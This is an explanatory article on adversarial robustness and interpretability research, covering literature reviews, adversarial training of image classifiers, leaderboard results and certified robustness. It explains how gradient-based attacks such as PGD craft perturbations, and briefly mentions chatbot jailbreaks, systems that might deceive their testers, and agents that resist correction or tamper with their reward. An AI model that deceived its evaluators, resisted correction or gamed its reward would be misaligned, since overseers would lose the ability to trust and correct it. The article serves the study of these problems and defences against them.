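# Adversarial robustness and interpretability as AI safety methods, and their limits

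## The risks and methods found in peer-reviewed AI safety research

Adversarial robustness and interpretability are two areas of technical AI safety research. Researchers working on adversarial robustness try to keep a model's behaviour correct when someone chooses inputs to break it. The input might be a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, or a request worded so that a chatbot gives instructions its developer trained it to withhold. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes and why, so that people can predict its behaviour or spot a fault before it does harm.

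Adversarial robustness and interpretability research both respond to the limited evidence that ordinary testing provides. A developer can test a model on only a tiny share of the inputs it will receive, and ordinary test inputs are mostly benign. Robustness researchers look for adversarial inputs, while interpretability researchers look inside the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give the usual reason for looking inside, which is that many researchers doubt that observed behaviour alone can support strong safety guarantees, particularly for systems that act with some independence and might deceive their testers.

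### Networks, language models and attackers

Nearly all of this research concerns neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers x (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, for instance) and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), which means it multiplies the list by a grid of numbers W, adds another list b, and applies a simple function σ to each result. Often σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The entries of h are its activations, which change with every input, and each position in h is one neuron. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Most interpretability methods analyze the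 activations a network produces for a particular input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead explores whether a language model can learn to read another network's weights directly.

Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad. For a classifier the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this over many examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Anyone who has the file can inspect the weights, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that it is hard to turn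 millions or billions of them into something a person can grasp.

The same calculus can be applied to inputs. With the weights held fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel shows which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to make the model do worse. Many attacks on image classifiers start from this calculation. Several explanation methods start from a similar one, the slope of one label's score with respect to each pixel, and treat a steep slope as a sign that the pixel mattered to the decision. Because these attacks and explanation methods share much of their mathematics, they also share some weaknesses.

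A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, with a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. They then train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and pass it through dozens of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and other parts work on each position separately. Each part computes f(x) from the current vector x and adds it back, so the new vector is x + f(x). This running sum is called the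 residual stream. Researchers often look there for what a model represents at a given moment, because every part reads from it and writes to it.

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Every attacker has white-box access to an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. That access is permanent because developers cannot recall weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Downloading the weights also lets outside researchers read the model's activations,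 which the developers of closed models can keep private.

### A count of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined which risks peer-reviewed safety research addresses and by what methods. They thought public debate had come to equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, and they wanted to see whether the published research matched that view.

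Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word for a stage in a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The search found 2,666 papers. Snowball sampling, which follows citations outward from a set of known papers (here 11 influential ones), added 117. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and excluded those that were not mainly about AI, lacked a stated safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. The search closed on 1 November 2023, and 383 papers remained after screening.

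They then sorted the risks into eight types, building on a scheme from the AI company DeepMind. Some entries below involve reinforcement learning, in which a program, or "agent", learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

| Risk type | Papers (share of labels) | What goes wrong | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 (23.2%) | Corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data lead the model to err | A test that flags inputs the model has probably misclassified |
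| Lack of monitoring | 72 (15.2%) | People cannot tell what the system is doing or why | Concept activation vectors, which look for a human concept in a network's activations |
| System misspecification | 66 (13.9%) | Designers misjudge the requirements, or the requirements change | Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 (12.0%) | The system's goals differ from what people want | Training language models on human feedback |
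| Unsafe exploration | 54 (11.4%) | An agent does damage while it tries things out | Reinforcement learning under explicit safety constraints |
| Adversarial attack | 49 (10.3%) | Someone manipulates inputs or training data on purpose | Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 (9.9%) | Conditions in use drift away from the training data | Training that favours features common to the old and new settings |
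| Undesirable behaviour | 20 (4.2%) | An agent resists correction or tampers with its own reward | Mathematical analysis of when an agent would accept correction |

Some papers address several risks, so the 383 papers have 475 risk labels in total. The percentages are shares of those labels. Of the papers themselves, 29% address noise and outliers and 13% address adversarial attacks.

Adversarial attacks rank only sixth, which looks low for so prominent a subject. The ranking depends heavily on counting attacks separately from random noise. Blur on a camera lens is noise, while a pattern computed to fool the classifier behind the lens is an attack. The distinction matters because a model can cope with nearly all random changes and still fail on the one an attacker picks. But many people use "robustness" to cover both. CSET's definition, for instance, includes deliberate attacks and accidental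 failures in unfamiliar settings. Under that broader definition, noise, attacks and shifting conditions together make up 206 of the 475 labels, or 43%.

Interpretability mostly addresses the second-largest risk, lack of monitoring. That category also includes violations of privacy and of ethical principles, so its 72 papers overstate the amount of interpretability research. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by method, they put only 21 (5.5%) under mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal workings inside a network. They put some related papers in other categories, such as a well-known check on whether heat maps of "important" pixels reflect the model at all, which they placed among the 48 papers on analysis frameworks.

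The largest group by method is applied algorithms, techniques that researchers built and tried out on data, with 115 papers (30.0%). In another 86 (22.5%), researchers trained and tested agents in simulation. Only seven papers (1.8%) involved real-world tests. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for a general audience, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that roughly two-thirds of papers propose or test a concrete technique and a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction.

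Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that applied algorithms often lack the rigorous guarantees of theoretical work. About 10% of the papers (34, or 8.9%, in their chart) offer algorithms with proofs, and these often lack experiments. The difference is large for a defence against attack, because an experiment shows only that the defence survived the attacks researchers tried, whereas a proof can cover every attack that a threat model allows, provided that its assumptions hold for the system people actually use.

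### What the count leaves out

The most important limitation of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is the date its search closed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers, 1,862 appeared in 2024 and 2025, after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had closed their search. Their review therefore predates most research on large language models, including most work on attacking chatbots and on tracing what happens inside them.

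The review acknowledges a second gap in its sources. Apart from what snowball sampling caught, it omits preprints and discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where parts of the safety community do much of their arguing. This omission and the wording of the search probably both underrepresent interpretability more than robustness. The search included "robust" but had no term for interpretation or explanation, so the databases could return an interpretability paper only if it also mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. The ratio between the two families of methods in this review is therefore a poor guide to their relative size.

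A count of papers also does not measure whether the methods work. It includes broken defences as well as sound ones, and later attacks broke many defences that had passed peer review. Independent verification may also be rare. In a small pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none in the alignment papers it coded. The sample is too small to generalise to the field, but the finding gives no reason to treat publication as a substitute for replication.

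### How the definition changes the picture

The two families are in the opposite order in Silva's count. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 761 papers, or 34.9% of the safety total. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to expose its failures, has 422 papers (19.3%), and adversarial robustness has only 127 (5.8%). Those two topics combined still have far fewer papers than interpretability.

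Part of this is a real difference in period and venue, and part comes from the sorting rules. Silva counted the robustness of language models and agents as safety, but put the robustness of narrow image models into a separate class for reliability. The rules were looser for interpretability, where research that gives general insight into how models represent things counted as safety even if it used a toy model. A comparison with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) shows how much such rules can affect classification. Of the papers in both datasets, Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 as safety. Silva's scheme put 27% of these under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

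The trend over time is more reliable than the ranking because Silva applied the same rules to every year. Research aimed at understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and evaluating them rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figures are based on only 34 papers, but they agree with an earlier map of the literature up to 2019. In that study, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that interpretability was the main driver of the field's growth. They also warned that explanation methods carry no guarantee against plausible but wrong explanations, and that no general defence worked against every adversarial attack.

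Researchers and advocates disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, says that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending algorithms fair are different problems and need different names. Others who favor a narrow definition fear that a broad one will draw work on catastrophes into partisan fights over content and diversity. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the foundational work always had a broad scope and that the attempt to narrow it came later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, because the field's boundaries affect whom policymakers treat as experts and which research gets priority. Silva makes the related complaint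 that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, although researchers have documented harm to them from deployed systems. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take neither side. They start from the older engineering definition of safety (freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment) and find that extinction risk and systemic injustice were both added later.

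## Adversarial training of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to answer correctly on the attacked inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where the attacker's limits are easy to state. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. This is an L∞ budget, because the L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and ship. Its usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and changes that small are usually hard to notice.

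### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the problem with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so its score is s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

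ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If a linear classifier's weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, their absolute values sum to 61.44, and an attacker who can change each input by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) can shift the score by up to about 1.93. This can lower a score *s* from 1 to −0.93, which reduces the probability of "cat" from 73% to 28% under the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each input contributes only about 0.0006 to the shift on average, but the total grows with the number of inputs even when the limit per input stays the same.

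Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less than an adversarial perturbation does. If every weight has size 0.02 and each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.035, about 55 times smaller. This is why training on noisy images gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks trained with random noise misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without it. Training on adversarial examples cut the error to 17.9%.

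Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this finds the most harmful change exactly. For a deep network, it relies on the slopes staying roughly constant for changes of up to ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not in the networks it examined, which were more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear approximation still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but a single step along the slope may miss the most harmful combination.

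### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimize this worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network.

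Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Training on one batch of images goes as follows:

1. Move every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and move the pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
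4. Repeat the step and the projection several times.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.

If a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. A random start might put it at 103. If the slope stays positive, steps of 2 move it to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10.

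Adversarial training depends on projected gradient descent (PGD) finding changes to an image that bring the loss close to its true maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The paper conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, because gradient steps could miss a rare change that produces a much higher loss.

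Their experiments also showed that training against a weaker attack is not enough. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD predicted one class for every image, although they could learn the task from ordinary images.

After adversarial training, their large CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy), compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It correctly classified 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy), and 64.2% when the attacker lacked its weights and had to compute the changes on a separately trained copy.

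### Setting a price on robustness

The min-max objective has no setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split a model's errors under attack into natural errors, on images it gets wrong anyway, and boundary errors, on images it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, minimises

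L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the model's output. The term L(f(x), y) penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The term with the maximum penalises any difference between the model's outputs before and after the attack, whatever the correct label is. The developer sets 1/λ, which acts as the price of instability. Training again uses PGD, with the attacker now trying to move the output away from where it started.

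Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ, the weight TRADES gives to robustness in training, for a small network on CIFAR-10. The network had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. Further robustness therefore required a greater loss of clean accuracy. The first 4.3-point drop in clean accuracy came with an 18-point gain in robust accuracy, while the next 5.3-point drop came with a gain of only 6. On the easier MNIST digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network from Mądry and colleagues.

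### Where results stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model. One of its older CIFAR-10 entries, a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, has 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies more than one image in four when the attacker has its weights.

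The model from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes listed as the record holder. It is the network from Bartoldson and colleagues with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its clean accuracy is 93.60% and its AutoAttack score is 75.28%, the highest on the leaderboard. But a gradient attack adapted to the added operation lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network, so the apparent gain came from a weakness in the standard test. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an adapted attack likewise lowered the MeanSparse score from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench ranks a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues first, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, MeanSparse has an AutoAttack score of 62.12%,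 which may also be too high, since adapted attacks lowered the other two scores.

The top of the leaderboard has changed little since then. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers still report gains on smaller networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the AutoAttack score of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. The leading models are much larger and have far higher AutoAttack scores.

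*VanillaBench* also measures how accurate a comparable model would have been without adversarial training, which papers on robust models usually leave out. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The numbers below come from the paper's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. The L2 norm in one row is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so limiting it restricts the total size of a change rather than the change to each pixel.

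| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model (points) | Same gap, ten most robust models | Mean gap to ordinary model of same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −5.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −21.2 | −17.5 |
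| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 |

The last column gives the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also benefit from better designs and sometimes from far more training data. The estimate is still approximate, partly because the baselines come from papers with different training recipes. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel also found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a similar one. Exact matches alone give gaps of 4.0 to 14.0 points.

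The accuracy gap between the leading robust model and the best ordinary model may matter more to someone choosing between them. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right. The leading robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when it is not under attack.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

Part of the explanation is that the robust task is harder to learn. A robust classifier has to be right not only at each training image, as an ordinary one does, but throughout a small box around it. Mądry and colleagues illustrated that a boundary separating these boxes can be much more complicated than one separating only the images. Learning such a boundary takes a larger network and apparently much more data. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to train their best model.

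With too little data, a network can also learn to resist attacks on its training images without becoming robust on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped at the 100th pass through the data, when the training step size first dropped, and then fell significantly as training continued. Developers can reduce this overfitting by stopping training early. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the error on attacked images held out from training to decide when to stop.

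Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in photographs that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image. The presence of ears is probably a robustly useful feature, while a texture too faint for a person to see might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks come to depend on both kinds.

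To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. If the alterations had exploited meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

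The alterations might have carried traces of visible, robust features into the images, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment that addresses this objection. They chose each new label by a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. A network that relied on visible shapes would learn that dogs are cats and do badly on real photographs. The network still got 43.7% right, which is hard to explain unless the faint patterns predict the label.

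This account also explains why a change computed on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. On this account, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it discourages a network from using those patterns, which help it predict the correct label. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that an explanation of a model's decisions cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on patterns that people cannot perceive.

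Fragile features probably don't explain all adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. The distinction affects how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust, because removing a blind spot need not remove useful information.

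Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which it must. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label flips at intervals of ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly is then wrong on all of them under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time with or without an attack. Photographs of cats and ships are not this close together, since people can still recognise most attacked images. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Their account explains why current methods lose accuracy, but it does not show that every method must.

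Another exception occurs at very small budgets. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with a budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. That budget is an eighth of the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

### What data and compute have bought

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the loss follows

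L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first fraction and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become.

The formulas indicated that the previous leading model was too large for its amount of training data. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more than the earlier model with 267 million. A larger training run produced the record of 73.71%. That run used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a large amount for images 32 pixels wide. Much of the compute goes into the attack, since a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

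The formulas also predict that scale alone will not solve the problem, because robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. This estimate extrapolates a very long way from runs of around 10²¹ operations and assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better method could change it considerably.

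The ceiling near 90% may reflect a flaw in the test more than in the networks. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. In some of these images the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a convincing picture of a different class. Assuming people would get every image right that the network did, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The human estimate is rough because it depends on three people who knew the purpose of the study.

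### Protection outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes its attack budget allows, but other budgets allow different changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter all 3,072 inputs slightly, for a combined L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 rules out a change that large but lets the attacker change a single input by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. A network can therefore resist one kind of attack and fail under the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks. This is apparently the robust accuracy they lose when the attacker can use whichever norm does the most harm. Mądry and colleagues had found that robustness carried over better on MNIST, where their L∞-trained network kept good accuracy under fairly large L2 changes,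 but they tested this only with PGD, so other attacks might have done more damage.

Protection can also end abruptly when the attacker's perturbation budget grows. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, trained with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value. No defence is possible at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey.

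The largest risk category in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review includes noise and corruption from natural causes. A network that withstands the worst change within 8/255 also withstands random noise of that size, but this adds little because such noise rarely fools an ordinary network. Fog, blur, poor contrast or an object in front of the camera can change pixels by far more than 8/255. The min-max objective gives no guarantee against these larger changes, so any protection has to come from more stable features that the network has learned.

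Scale seems to help more directly with changes of this kind. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on random perturbations, common corruptions, artistic renderings, added objects and overlaid geometric patterns. It measured attack success rate, the share of images a model classified correctly before a change but incorrectly after it. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an average rate of 10.3%. It did about as well as models trained on roughly 155 times as many images, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the careful selection of its data.

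They fine-tuned three 50-layer networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns, and the improvement carried over to patterns with different shapes but not to patterns in new colours. They did not test networks trained with the small budgets described above.

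## Certificates that small changes cannot alter an answer

A stronger attack could still lower the 73.71% robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated budget alters the model's answer. The certified radius is the largest change the proof covers. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have such a proof. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy against the worst possible attacker, and accuracy under actual attacks is an upper bound, as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) points out.

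### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with a classifier of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f and build a new one, g, on top of it. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to every pixel value, runs f on many such noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then g still answers "cat" after any change whose L2 norm is smaller than

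R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, p = 0.9 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. An attacker limited to an L2 change of 1 could change one pixel value over its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

The proof works because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and that the share for "cat" then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of δ. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, a change of 0.3 lowers the share to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" loses its majority.

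This formula assumes all the other votes went to a single rival class. If the runner-up's share is q, the full result is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives 0.73 instead of 0.64 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.05. This is the largest radius that can be certified from f's vote shares alone.

Since nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
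2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If that value is above one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of samples limits the radius even when every vote agrees. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this bound is about 0.99993 and its Φ⁻¹ is 3.81, so R cannot exceed about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A million votes would raise the limit only to 2.17. The limit grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also makes the object harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

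An ordinary network does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Other researchers put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser is often a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser misestimates some of the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier learned from. They used steps similar to PGD to search for noise that made this problem worse, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 64% at a radius of 1, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues. They tested only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be off by several points.

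### Bounds that pass through the layers

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron can take when the input varies within the budget. Consider a network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

A positive score s means "cat". The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives h₁ a range of 0 to 2 and h₂ a range of 0 to 1. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a lower bound on s of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the method cannot certify "cat".

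No allowed input produces a negative score. h₁ is 0 only when x is −1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is 1, so these cannot happen together. The true range of s is 0.5 to 1.5. The interval method ignores this connection between the neurons, so its range is three times too wide. Another layer would start from this range and widen it again. If each of ten layers tripled the width, the final range would be about 59,000 times too wide.

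Complete verifiers, which give an exact answer if they have enough time, solve this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, then h₂ is exactly 0 and h₁ is between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0, then h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. In both cases the score s is at least 0.5, so it is positive and the proof is complete. But every neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

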